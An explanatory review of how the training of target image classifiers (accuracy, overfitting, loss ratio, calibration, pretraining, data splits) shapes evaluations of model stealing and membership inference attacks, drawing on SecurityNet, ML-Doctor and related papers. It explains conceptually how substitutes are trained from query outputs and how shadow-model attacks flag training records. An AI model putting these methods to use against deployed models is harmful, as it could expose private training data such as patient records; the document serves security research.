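# How the training of target models affects evaluations of model stealing and membership inference

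## What are these attacks, and what counts as a well-trained target?

Model stealing and membership inference are two attacks on machine-learning models. In model stealing, an attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers uses those answers to build a copy. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular example, such as one patient's record, was in the model's training data. Researchers call the model under attack the target model, or sometimes the victim. They usually train it themselves, and how they train it affects the results they measure.

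Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, saved copies of one image classifier at successive points in its training and ran the same membership inference attack on each. Against the earliest copy, the attack did no better than guessing. Against the last copy, which was also the most accurate on new images, it identified many training images with hardly any false alarms. Whether the model appeared safe or leaky therefore depended on when training stopped, since the architecture, data and attack were the same. More accurate models do not always leak more, however. When Rahmani and colleagues trained the same architecture on randomly altered images, it became even more accurate and leaked very little. They complain that papers often leave out what state the target was in, which makes results hard to compare.

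### How a classifier learns

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, an image classifier computes a probability for every class, such as 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for fox. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's label for the photograph, and that probability is its confidence. A company that sells access to a classifier may return all the probabilities or only the label.

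Training starts from examples whose correct labels the trainer already has. A loss function turns each of the model's answers into a penalty, and for classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log(probability that the model gives to the true class)

A probability of 0.99 on the true class gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the average loss, shifts the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. One full pass over the training data is called an epoch.

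The purpose of lowering the loss on training examples is to get good answers on new ones. To check for this, researchers keep part of their data, the test set, out of training. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on fresh data from the same population. The standard remedies are early stopping (ending the training when results on held-back data stop improving), weight decay (pulling the weights towards smaller values) and data augmentation (cropping, flipping or recolouring the images at random, so that the model rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice).

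Training loss can keep falling after training accuracy has reached 100%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network which already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Accuracy does not measure this extra confidence, but an attacker who can read the network's probabilities can use it.

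### Model stealing, step by step

To steal a model, an attacker first collects inputs, which may come from the same source as the target's training data, a related source or an unrelated one, or may be generated artificially. The attacker sends these to the target as queries and records the labels, probabilities or, occasionally, explanations it returns. The attacker then trains a new model, the substitute, to give the same answers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack this way and uses the number of queries as the common measure of the effort it takes. In rarer attacks, the attacker works out the target's weights directly instead of training a substitute.

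Researchers judge the result with two main metrics, computed over N test inputs. The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Attack accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[substitute's label = true label]

Fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[substitute's label = target's label]

Some papers call fidelity agreement. (In papers on membership inference, "attack accuracy" means something else, namely the share of correct guesses about who was a member.)

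The two metrics suit different attackers. A thief who wants a working product for less than it cost to build cares about accuracy. Someone who wants to study the copy to plan further attacks on the target needs fidelity, so the copy must reproduce the target's mistakes too. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that the two goals conflict whenever the target makes errors. Suppose the target is right on 800 of 1,000 test images. A perfect copy has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy. A copy that is right on 900 images must disagree with the target on at least 100, so its fidelity cannot exceed 90%.

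Attack accuracy therefore depends partly on how well the target was trained. A perfect copy of a target that is right 60% of the time scores 60%, and a reader who looks only at attack accuracy could mistake that for a weak attack.

### Membership inference, step by step

*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as using an exact input and access to a trained model to infer whether the input was in the training set. An input that was in the set is called a member, and any other input is a non-member. Membership can be sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that a patient's record is a member reveals that patient's diagnosis.

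In a membership inference attack, the attacker queries the target with an example, computes a score from the response, and declares the example a member of the training set if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the negative loss. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss suggests membership.

A low loss is only a hint that the target trained on an example, because some examples are easy for any model. A plain photograph of a cat may have a tiny loss either way. Better attacks correct for this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the technique. Because the attacker knows which examples each shadow model trained on, they can train a classifier to tell a model's outputs on members from its outputs on non-members.

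*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses shadow models differently in its likelihood ratio attack, LiRA. For each example, the attacker trains some shadow models with it and some without it, then fits a bell curve to each group's results. The score is the likelihood of the target's response under the "with" curve divided by its likelihood under the "without" curve. This tests whether the target responds to the example as a model trained on it would, which is fairer than testing whether the loss is low.

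The attacker still has to choose a threshold. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) have the attacker train a separate model on similar data and pick the threshold that catches the most members on that model while keeping false alarms under a chosen limit. Many evaluations instead tune the threshold on the target's own members and non-members, which is easier. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) object that an outside attacker would not have that information.

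Unlike the attacker, the evaluator of a membership inference attack must know which records were in the target's training set. Evaluators usually train the target on half of a dataset and keep the other half as non-members. This gives clean membership labels, but training on only half the data tends to keep the target's accuracy below published figures for the same architecture.

### What "well trained" can mean

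The terms "well trained" and "overfitted" cover at least six properties of a target that can vary separately, though papers often use each term as if it described a single property.

The first criterion for a well-trained target is test accuracy, judged against a reference result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, call a target inadequately trained when it falls short of the best result for its own architecture. They compare security models, which researchers released alongside papers on machine-learning security or privacy, with benchmark models, which are public models trained to do as well as the architecture allows. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, compare the target with the best result for the task across all architectures. They accept it as competitive if its accuracy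 is at most 5% lower in relative terms, so if the best model scores 96%, the target needs at least 91.2%. A small, old network can therefore be adequately trained by Zhang and colleagues' standard without being competitive by this one.

The accuracy gap, which many papers call the overfitting level, is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues count a target as non-overfitted if its gap is at most 10 percentage points, a limit they chose to be permissive. A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. For example, a classifier whose training was stopped after a few minutes may score 41% on its training data and 40% on the test set, which is a smaller gap than most useful models have.

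Jebreel and Sánchez define the loss ratio as average test loss divided by average training loss. Unlike the accuracy gap, it depends on the model's confidence. In an invented example, models A and B each correctly classify all of their training images and 92 of 100 test images. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model gives the same probability to every image in a group.

| | Model A | Model B |
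|---|---|---|
| Probability of true class, training images | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Probability of true class, 92 correct test images | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probability of true class, 8 wrong test images | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy gap | 8 points | 8 points |
| Average training loss | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Average test loss | 0.226 | 0.287 |
| Loss ratio | 2.1 | 29 |

The two models have the same accuracy, but an attacker can identify members far more easily with Model B. Any threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 separates its members from non-members perfectly. With Model A, 92 of the 100 non-members look exactly like members, and only the eight it misclassifies stand out. Real models are much messier, but the accuracy gap would not reveal this difference there either.

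The loss ratio can also mislead. The abandoned classifier above would have a ratio near 1, since it does about equally badly on everything. And when training loss is close to zero, a tiny change in it changes the ratio a lot.

Calibration is a related property, and papers sometimes run the two together. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, Guo and colleagues write, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch over the bins, weighting each by its size:

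ECE = Σ (bin size / n) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Researchers normally measure calibration on test data alone, whereas the loss ratio compares test data with training data. A network's accuracy doesn't determine how well calibrated it is. Guo and colleagues describe networks whose test accuracy keeps improving while their test loss gets worse, though *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of network are both accurate and well calibrated. "Trained to its best" is therefore ambiguous, because the epoch with the lowest error on held-out data may be far from the epoch with the lowest loss. Two researchers could have good reasons to stop the same training run at different points, and they would then attack different targets.

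The target's starting weights also matter. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while a pretrained model starts with weights already fitted to a large general dataset. The trainer then fine-tunes the pretrained model on a smaller dataset, usually for far fewer epochs. A membership inference evaluation of a fine-tuned model has to specify which of the two datasets the members belong to. In model stealing, the substitute may be pretrained too. Oliynyk and colleagues note that this can help the attacker when the pretraining data resemble the target's task, and that papers often don't mention it.

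Finally, the number of passes over the data, or epochs, varies. Developers commonly train image classifiers for dozens of epochs but may train large generative models for only one. The number in a paper's methods section can be misleading. Jebreel and Sánchez trained their baseline models for up to 100 epochs, stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, and attacked the best saved version, which may have had far fewer than 100 epochs of training.

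### Measuring membership inference

Once the attacker has fixed a threshold, every tested example is a true positive (TP, a member that the attack flags), a false positive (FP, a non-member that it flags), a false negative (FN, a member that it misses) or a true negative (TN, a non-member that it leaves alone). Two rates follow:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags as members. A looser threshold raises both.

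AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, sums up all thresholds at once:

AUC = probability(random member scores above random non-member) + ½ · probability(they tie)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the score is the probability of the true class, Model B has an AUC of 1. For Model A, a random member scores higher than the eight misclassified non-members and ties with the other 92. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.08 + 0.92/2 = 0.54.

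Carlini and colleagues object to averages of this kind, and they have a thought experiment against plain accuracy that shows why. One attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and tosses a coin for everybody else. Another is right 50.05% of the time about anyone at all. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the attack with the certain hits can expose a particular person. AUC has the same weakness, since much of it comes from thresholds so loose that no sensible attacker would use them. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend the TPR at a low FPR. In the notation of *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacks against image generators, with τ for the threshold and α for the permitted false-positive rate:

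TPR at FPR α = max { TPR(τ) : FPR(τ) ≤ α }

Common choices of α are 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%. At 1%, Model B scores 100%. Model A scores 0%, because any threshold loose enough to catch its members also flags 92% of the non-members. The metric requires plenty of data because, with 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so one odd image can change the result.

None of these metrics depends on how common members are. The attacker's confidence in a flagged name does. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged examples that really are members:

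PPV = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the share of members among the examples tested. Most evaluations set it to one half. Jayaraman and colleagues consider this unrealistic. In their example, the members are patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic, and the non-members are the rest of the city. An attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% has a PPV of 99% if half of the candidates are members. If only one in a hundred is a member, the PPV falls to about 50%, meaning that about half of the candidates the attack labels as members are non-members.

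The formula should use the rates that the attack actually achieves on the target, as Jebreel and Sánchez insist. A threshold tuned on shadow models may produce more false positives than the attacker intended. In the example, if one candidate in a hundred is a member and the FPR is 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the PPV drops from 50% to 17%.

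## How well trained are the models that researchers attack?

Many target models have test accuracy well below what their architectures can reach. The broadest evidence comes from SecurityNet, a database of public image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues posted in 2023 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024.

### How SecurityNet compares targets

Zhang and colleagues listed image datasets from Papers with Code, a site that links papers to their code and results, and from Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions. They then searched for public classifiers trained on each dataset. Many came from standard software libraries such as torchvision, and others from competitions and research repositories, where quality varies more. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates, files that would not load and models with extremely low accuracy.

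A second search covered four years of papers from ten leading conferences in security, machine learning and computer vision. The security models came from this search, and all other models counted as benchmark models, including those of less certain quality.

The result was 910 classifiers, 665 benchmark models and 245 security models, which cover 42 datasets and 220 architectures. The security models are much less varied than the benchmark models. Most are simple, popular networks such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and most were trained on one of three small datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The two CIFAR datasets each contain 60,000 photographs of 32×32 pixels, with 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. SVHN contains pictures of house numbers.

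A small network may score lower than a large one however well it is trained, so Zhang and colleagues compared the security models only with benchmark models of similar architecture. On both CIFAR datasets, the security models formed two clusters, one more accurate than the other, but both less accurate than the benchmark models.

The search found no public target models from papers on model stealing or membership inference. Most of the security models it found come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Researchers in that field often train a model on such inputs to make it more resistant to them, which usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall in accuracy to a lack of tuning, but the researchers may have knowingly accepted some of it in exchange for that resistance.

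The gaps between training and test accuracy also suggest that the security models are imperfect stand-ins for the targets in membership papers. The security models had about the same gap as the benchmark models on CIFAR-10 and generally a smaller one on CIFAR-100. Because their test accuracy was lower, their training accuracy must have been lower too. Many targets in membership papers, by contrast, classify their training images perfectly but do badly on new ones.

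Zhang and colleagues had to rely on published figures for the attack papers. They picked eleven well-known papers on the two attacks, and in all eleven the researchers trained their own targets from scratch. The CIFAR-100 targets in these papers had an average accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 78.5% for SecurityNet's CIFAR-100 benchmark models. This comparison is looser than the first because Zhang and colleagues do not say that they matched the architectures. The 69.0% average must also come from fewer than eleven papers, since several of them deal with other subjects, such as recommender systems or location data. Two further papers, both from 2022, had CIFAR-10 targets with accuracies of 79% and 77%, and one of them had a CIFAR-100 target with an accuracy of 20%.

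Much better targets were available by then. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) attacked a ResNet with 93.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet, another standard image network, with 82.8% on CIFAR-100. They complained that many membership inference papers omitted the target's training and test accuracy. They found only a handful that gave both, and in some of those the target's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by more than 35 points, in one case by more than 80. They considered such models useless in practice and warned against generalising from them to well-trained ones.

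### Why research targets are weaker

The simplest reason is that attack researchers spend their effort on the attack. Getting the best from an architecture means trying many combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the batch size and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Zhang and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect security researchers to put as much work into tuning as people who compete on accuracy.

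*ML-Doctor* (2021), one of their examples, studies several attacks, including the two discussed here. It trained twenty targets, five architectures on each of four datasets, all with the same hyperparameters and for 300 epochs. All twenty reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy ranged from 91.6% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) to 51.7% on STL10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). Using the same settings throughout rules them out as a cause of differences between targets. But those settings may suit some architectures and datasets better than others, in which case some targets are closer to their best performance than others.

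Computing power is another constraint, especially in membership inference. Shadow models have to imitate the target, so if training the target takes more computation, training each shadow model does too. For their CIFAR experiments, Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models that took about six minutes each to train, or roughly 26 hours in total if one machine trained them in turn. At five hours per model, the same attack would have needed 1,280 hours, or more than seven weeks. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used only 64 shadow models.

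Finally, the target may get only a fraction of the data. A common membership experiment splits a dataset into four equal parts:

- one part trains the target and supplies the members;
- one part tests the target and supplies the non-members;
- one part trains the shadow model;
- one part supplies the shadow model's non-members.

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so a model normally trains on 500 images per class. If an evaluator pools all 60,000 images and splits them into four equal parts, the target trains on only 15,000 images, or 150 per class, which is 30% of the usual number.

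*ML-Doctor* used this four-way split. It took 13,000 labelled images from STL10, so each STL10 target was trained on 3,250, shrunk to 32×32 pixels. The ResNet-18 target scored 100% on its training images and 52.4% on the test set. On Fashion-MNIST, where a quarter of the data is 17,500 images, the same architecture scored 90.9% on the test set. Fashion-MNIST images are also easier to classify, so the number of training images can't explain the whole difference.

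Carlini and colleagues trained each target model on half of its dataset, a less drastic reduction. Their CIFAR-100 target, trained on 25,000 images, still reached only 60% test accuracy, and their ImageNet target reached 65%. Both had 100% training accuracy.

Model stealing experiments don't need non-members, so experimenters can often train the target on the full training set. But when the attacker is assumed to have data from the same source as the target's owner, they may train the target on half of the training set and give the other half to the attacker, as Oliynyk and colleagues describe.

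An evaluator can get a better target without splitting the data by attacking a public model that somebody else trained on all of it, but then there may be no data left for shadow models. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with SecurityNet, so they assumed that the attacker already knows some of the target's members, which makes the attacker less realistic. Rezaei and Liu went further and revealed the membership of up to 80% of the examples.

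Withholding training data from a target model is easier to justify than neglecting to tune it. A target trained on 15,000 images may be about as good as a model trained on that many images can be, so it could reasonably represent the model of a hospital with a modest archive of scans, though not that of a company with millions of photographs. A badly tuned target represents only the models of owners who also neglected tuning.

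### What model-stealing papers attack

In an August 2025 review of model stealing, Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 describe attacks on image classifiers, and the review tallies what those 47 used.

| Dataset for the target | Papers (of 47) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18 |
| SVHN | 15 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 13 |
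| CIFAR-100 | 8 |

All but two of the papers used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Most papers tested two or four datasets, so they often used several easy ones.

The target architectures are also familiar. ResNet-34 was a target in 20 of the 47 papers, and AlexNet, LeNet and ResNet-18 in nine each. AlexNet dates from 2012 and LeNet from the 1990s. None of the papers attacked a vision transformer or an EfficientNet, newer families that Oliynyk and colleagues rank among the top performers on CIFAR-10.

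In another 13 papers, researchers attacked networks they had designed themselves. It is hard to judge how well these networks were trained, because there are no published best results to compare them with. Six papers did not fully describe the target's architecture.

Only 7 of the 47 papers report whether the target was pretrained, while 18 report this for the substitute. Of the 7, one trained the target from scratch, three started from pretrained weights and three did both. The missing information matters because pretraining can make up for a small dataset, so two targets with the same architecture and training images may differ greatly in how well trained they are. If the target and the substitute were both pretrained on the same data, the attacker also starts with an advantage that doesn't come from the queries.

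The review's inventory of experiments lists the datasets and architectures used. It is good evidence that stealing research has concentrated on easy tasks and older networks, and that papers leave out important details. But it does not list the target models' accuracy, so it does not show whether those networks were trained badly.

### Has practice improved?

The models that researchers attack are not consistently well trained. Two of the 2024 model stealing papers in the review attacked ResNet-34, and a 2025 paper attacked AlexNet and ResNet-50, so the choice of architecture had hardly changed.

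In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, published in May 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues set out to test attacks under many kinds of data, architecture and training. Their baseline target is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with 99.98% training accuracy and 62.34% test accuracy. The table compares it with CIFAR-100 targets from the earlier papers.

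| Paper | Year | Target | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and Liu | 2020 | AlexNet | 92.5% | 43.9% |
| Rezaei and Liu | 2020 | ResNet | 95.8% | 74.1% |
| Rezaei and Liu | 2020 | DenseNet | 99.98% | 82.8% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2021 | Wide ResNet, half the data | 100% | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | ResNet-18 | 99.98% | 62.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | ResNet-50 | 99.98% | 61.9% |
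| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | ResNet-50, pretrained | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Swin-T (a vision transformer), pretrained | 98.9% | 85.3% |

The standard target of 2026 is about as accurate as Carlini and colleagues' target of 2021, and 16 points less accurate than the average SecurityNet benchmark model. The gap between its training and test accuracy is nearly 38 points, almost four times the limit that Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer set for a non-overfitted model. Its average loss is 0.0054 on training images and 1.68 on test images, a ratio of about 312.

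Longer training would probably not have helped. Chen and colleagues' target had already reached 61.6% test accuracy by epoch 110, and the remaining 90 epochs added less than one point, while the training loss fell to a tenth of its earlier value. Larger networks made little difference, as ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 finished within two points of ResNet-18. But pretraining on ImageNet raised ResNet-50 from 61.9% to 81.5%. This suggests that the targets trained from scratch needed more data or a training recipe that made better use of it, such as one with heavier augmentation. Chen and colleagues set part of each dataset aside for the attacker, as the usual design requires, which left less for training the targets.

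Their other datasets produced less extreme targets. The CIFAR-10 target reached 89.1% with a gap of 10.9 points, just over the limit. The target for a 100-class portion of ImageNet had 76.4% test accuracy and a gap of 4.5 points. Targets can therefore differ in how overfitted they are, even within one paper.

Some researchers have become more careful. Jebreel and Sánchez, for example, use early stopping, and in 2026 Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer proposed limits on accuracy and overfitting that evaluators can check a target against. A few papers cannot establish a trend, but Chen and colleagues' standard target shows that heavily overfitted models are still in use. Their paper does improve on many of those that Rezaei and Liu criticised in 2020 by reporting the training and test accuracy and loss of its main targets, so readers can see how accurate and how overfitted those models were.

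## Does a better-trained classifier resist copying?

If many research targets are weaker than the models that companies deploy, it matters whether weak and strong targets are equally easy to copy. Zhang and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question in 2023, on SecurityNet. Among accurate targets, higher accuracy went with worse copies, but among the weakest targets it went with better ones. Two years earlier, *ML-Doctor* had reported that stealing gets harder as a target overfits. This gives only limited support to the trend among weak targets because, apart from two small experiments, one on the number of epochs and one on a privacy defence, neither study varied a target's training while keeping its architecture and data the same.

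### The SecurityNet experiment

Zhang and colleagues attacked 389 benchmark models, which classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, ImageNet or CUB-200-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species). The attacker had half of the target's training images, sent each one to the target (25,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 model) and recorded the probability the target assigned to every class. The attacker then trained a ResNet-18 substitute for 30 epochs to reproduce those probabilities.

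For four of the datasets, Zhang and colleagues report how the copy's accuracy varied with the target's. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two, which ranges from −1 (all points on a falling line) through 0 (no linear trend) to +1 (all points on a rising line). The last column gives the copies' average accuracy divided by the targets' average accuracy.

| Dataset | Correlation between target accuracy and attack accuracy | Copies' accuracy ÷ targets' accuracy |
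|---|---|---|
| SVHN | −0.603 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.693 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet | −0.844 | 0.496 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.873 | not given |

A correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. On CIFAR-10, the targets' accuracies range from roughly 92% to 97% and their copies' from roughly 74% to 79%, a spread of only about five points among the copies. The differences on ImageNet are much larger. Most ImageNet targets with more than 75% accuracy produced copies with less than 40%. The copy of RegNetY-320, a network with about 145 million weights, reached 25.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack will probably fail against high-performing models.

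SecurityNet also states that Jagielski and colleagues had already observed the negative correlation. The closest result in that earlier paper is for a different attack, which calculates the target's weights directly. Its fidelity fell from 100% to 99.98% as the networks grew from 50,000 to 100,000 weights, and the larger networks were also slightly more accurate. But Jagielski and colleagues attribute the drop to numerical errors, which become more common when there are more weights to recover. This is little evidence about attacks that train a substitute, so the earlier paper gives the SecurityNet result little support.

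Zhang and colleagues measured both fidelity and attack accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.991 across all 389 targets. The later analysis mainly uses attack accuracy. Some of the correlation must come from differences between datasets, since SVHN copies did well on both measures and bird copies did badly on both. The two measures differ only on images that the target gets wrong, so for a 95% accurate target they can differ by at most five points. But five points is also the whole spread of the CIFAR-10 copies, so the trend in fidelity on that dataset could be weaker than the trend in accuracy.

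### The reversal among weak targets

The CIFAR-10 security models fell into two clusters. The correlation between target accuracy and attack accuracy was negative (−0.362) in the more accurate cluster, as it was for the benchmark models, but positive (+0.998) in the less accurate cluster.

SecurityNet's benchmark targets with about 95% accuracy yielded copies with about 76% accuracy. A researcher who had tested only weak targets would badly overestimate how well such accurate targets can be copied. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weak targets were 65% to 80% accurate and every copy was two points less accurate than its target. The researcher would then expect a copy of a 95% target to be 93% accurate. The researcher would also warn companies that improving a classifier makes it easier to steal, although the accurate targets were harder to steal under this attack.

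Part of the reversal may be simple arithmetic. A copy can be more or less accurate than its target only because of images on which the two give different labels, so

|attack accuracy − target accuracy| ≤ 1 − fidelity

A copy with 90% fidelity must have an accuracy within ten percentage points of its target's. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the weak targets had copies with high fidelity but varying accuracy. One would expect this if the copies were about equally faithful and inherited their targets' errors. The +0.998 correlation would then mean only that faithful copies of poor classifiers are also poor. Testing whether the better of the weak targets were easier to copy would require the correlation between the targets' accuracy and their copies' fidelity, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

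The negative trend among benchmark models needs another explanation. Their CIFAR-10 copies were nearly 20 points less accurate than the targets, so the targets' accuracy did not limit the copies.

### Overfitting and the number of epochs

*ML-Doctor* attacked each of its twenty targets with a substitute of the same architecture, trained for 50 epochs on the target's output probabilities. In one of its two stealing set-ups, the attacker's images came from the same dataset as the target's training images but did not overlap with them. The table shows the results for SimpleCNN, a small four-layer network. Membership inference here uses a shadow model, and random guessing would score 50%.

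| Dataset | Target's test accuracy | Accuracy gap | Fidelity of the copy | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3% | 9.7 points | 93.2% | 55.9% |
| UTKFace | 81.8% | 18.2 points | 90.7% | 62.6% |
| CelebA | 70.7% | 29.3 points | 80.3% | 64.5% |
| STL10 | 51.7% | 48.3 points | 66.3% | 77.4% |

As the gap widens, the copies become less faithful and membership inference becomes more accurate. Across all the targets, the success of the two attacks had a correlation of −0.821. The team's explanation is that an overfitted target has memorised some of its training images. This makes members easier to identify, but it also makes the target's behaviour harder to reproduce with other images, which are usually all the attacker has.

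*Holistic Risk Assessment of Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Yang, 2022) repeated the design with twelve targets on the same four datasets. It also found that the targets most exposed to membership inference were the hardest to steal, but it adds little independent evidence because it reused the datasets.

*ML-Doctor* also varied the length of training directly, on its two face-photograph datasets, UTKFace and CelebA. As training increased from 10 to 100 epochs, membership inference got easier and stealing got harder, and both levelled off at around 100 epochs. The paper attributes the plateau to 100 epochs usually being enough to train a good target, with further training having no obvious effect on overfitting. The learning rate may also have contributed. In the paper's standard recipe, it starts at 0.01 and drops to 0.001 at epoch 50 and 0.0001 at epoch 100, after which the weights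 barely change, so a different schedule could move the plateau.

### Is an overfitted target just an inaccurate one?

Zhang and colleagues cite *ML-Doctor* as a second case of the positive correlation that they found among weak security models. The link depends on the fact that all twenty *ML-Doctor* targets classify every training image correctly:

accuracy gap = training accuracy − test accuracy = 1 − test accuracy

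The targets with a larger gap between training and test accuracy are also the ones with lower test accuracy. For these targets, "more overfitted targets are harder to copy" therefore means the same as "less accurate targets are harder to copy".

The algebra is correct, but the *ML-Doctor* trend comes largely from comparing different datasets, whereas Zhang and colleagues calculated their correlations within each dataset. STL10 is harder than Fashion-MNIST for both the target and the substitute. The number of queries also differs, because the attacker gets a quarter of each dataset: 3,250 images for STL10, about 5,500 for UTKFace, 17,500 for Fashion-MNIST and about 50,600 for CelebA. The number of queries can't fully explain the trend, because CelebA had the most and its copy was only the third most faithful.

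Among SecurityNet's own benchmark models, the relationship between target accuracy and copy quality depends on whether models are compared across datasets or within one. Across datasets, they follow the *ML-Doctor* pattern. SVHN targets are very accurate and gave excellent copies, while ImageNet targets average 73.1% and gave copies that average 36.3%. Within SVHN and within ImageNet, the more accurate targets gave worse copies. Both patterns can hold at once, so the *ML-Doctor* comparison neither confirms the reversal among weak CIFAR-10 models nor contradicts the trend among strong ones.

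The epoch experiment keeps the dataset fixed, but a target trained for 10 epochs probably doesn't classify all of its training images correctly, so the gap between its training and test accuracy would not equal 1 minus its test accuracy. Test accuracy normally rises early in training. If it did here, the more accurate targets were harder to copy, which matches SecurityNet's results for strong models but not for weak ones.

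*ML-Doctor* also provides a more direct check. It retrained SimpleCNN on the same data with DP-SGD, which protects privacy by limiting how much any one example can change the weights and by adding random noise to each training step. Test accuracy fell on every dataset. Membership inference with a shadow model fell to the level of random guessing, which suggests that most of the overfitting had gone. The table gives the results for one of the two noise settings.

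| Dataset | Test accuracy without and with DP-SGD | Fidelity of the copy without and with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 70.6%, 65.4% | 80.3%, 90.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3%, 83.0% | 93.2%, 92.8% |
| UTKFace | 81.8%, 69.8% | 90.7%, 84.5% |
| STL10 | 51.6%, 34.7% | 66.3%, 50.1% |

Fidelity rose by ten points on CelebA, hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST and fell on the other two datasets. Neither accuracy nor overfitting alone explains this, since the loss of accuracy should have lowered fidelity on all four datasets and the reduction in overfitting should have raised it. Copies did worse the more accuracy their targets lost, so it may be that reducing overfitting makes a target easier to copy while reducing accuracy makes it harder. This is only a guess, because there are just four datasets and noise changes the target in other ways too. But the results do show that "overfitted" and "inaccurate"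 are not interchangeable once training accuracy is no longer 100%.

### Architecture and the quality of the substitute

SecurityNet's benchmark models differ in much more than accuracy. The more accurate ImageNet models are often newer, and they may also be larger, have a different design and come from a more elaborate training recipe. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack worked less well on newer ImageNet models and suggest that their higher accuracy is the reason. The data fit equally well with newer architectures being harder for a ResNet-18 to imitate and also happening to be more accurate. RegNetY-320 differs from the substitute in both size and design, so its 25.6% can't be used to separate the effects of size and design. Correlations within a single architecture would help, but Zhang and colleagues don't give any.

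Zhang and colleagues also tried a larger substitute, WRN-50. If the small substitute were unable to represent a complex target, a larger one should have done better. Instead, attack accuracy fell by an average of 5.8% on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. They take this as evidence that larger substitutes don't help against public models. It could also mean that the larger network was poorly trained, particularly if it too had only 30 epochs.

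SecurityNet's accurate targets may well have resisted copying because the substitutes were poorly trained. SecurityNet's CIFAR-10 copies reached about 76% with 25,000 queries. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues reached 86.5% on the same dataset with 4,000 queries and ordinary supervised training, against a target with 95.75% accuracy. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) used a ResNet-18, as SecurityNet did, but started it from weights pretrained on ImageNet. With 20,000 queries that returned only labels, its copies reached between 93% and 94% against each of three targets. SecurityNet's targets therefore resisted a fairly weak attack, and we can't infer that they would resist a stronger one.

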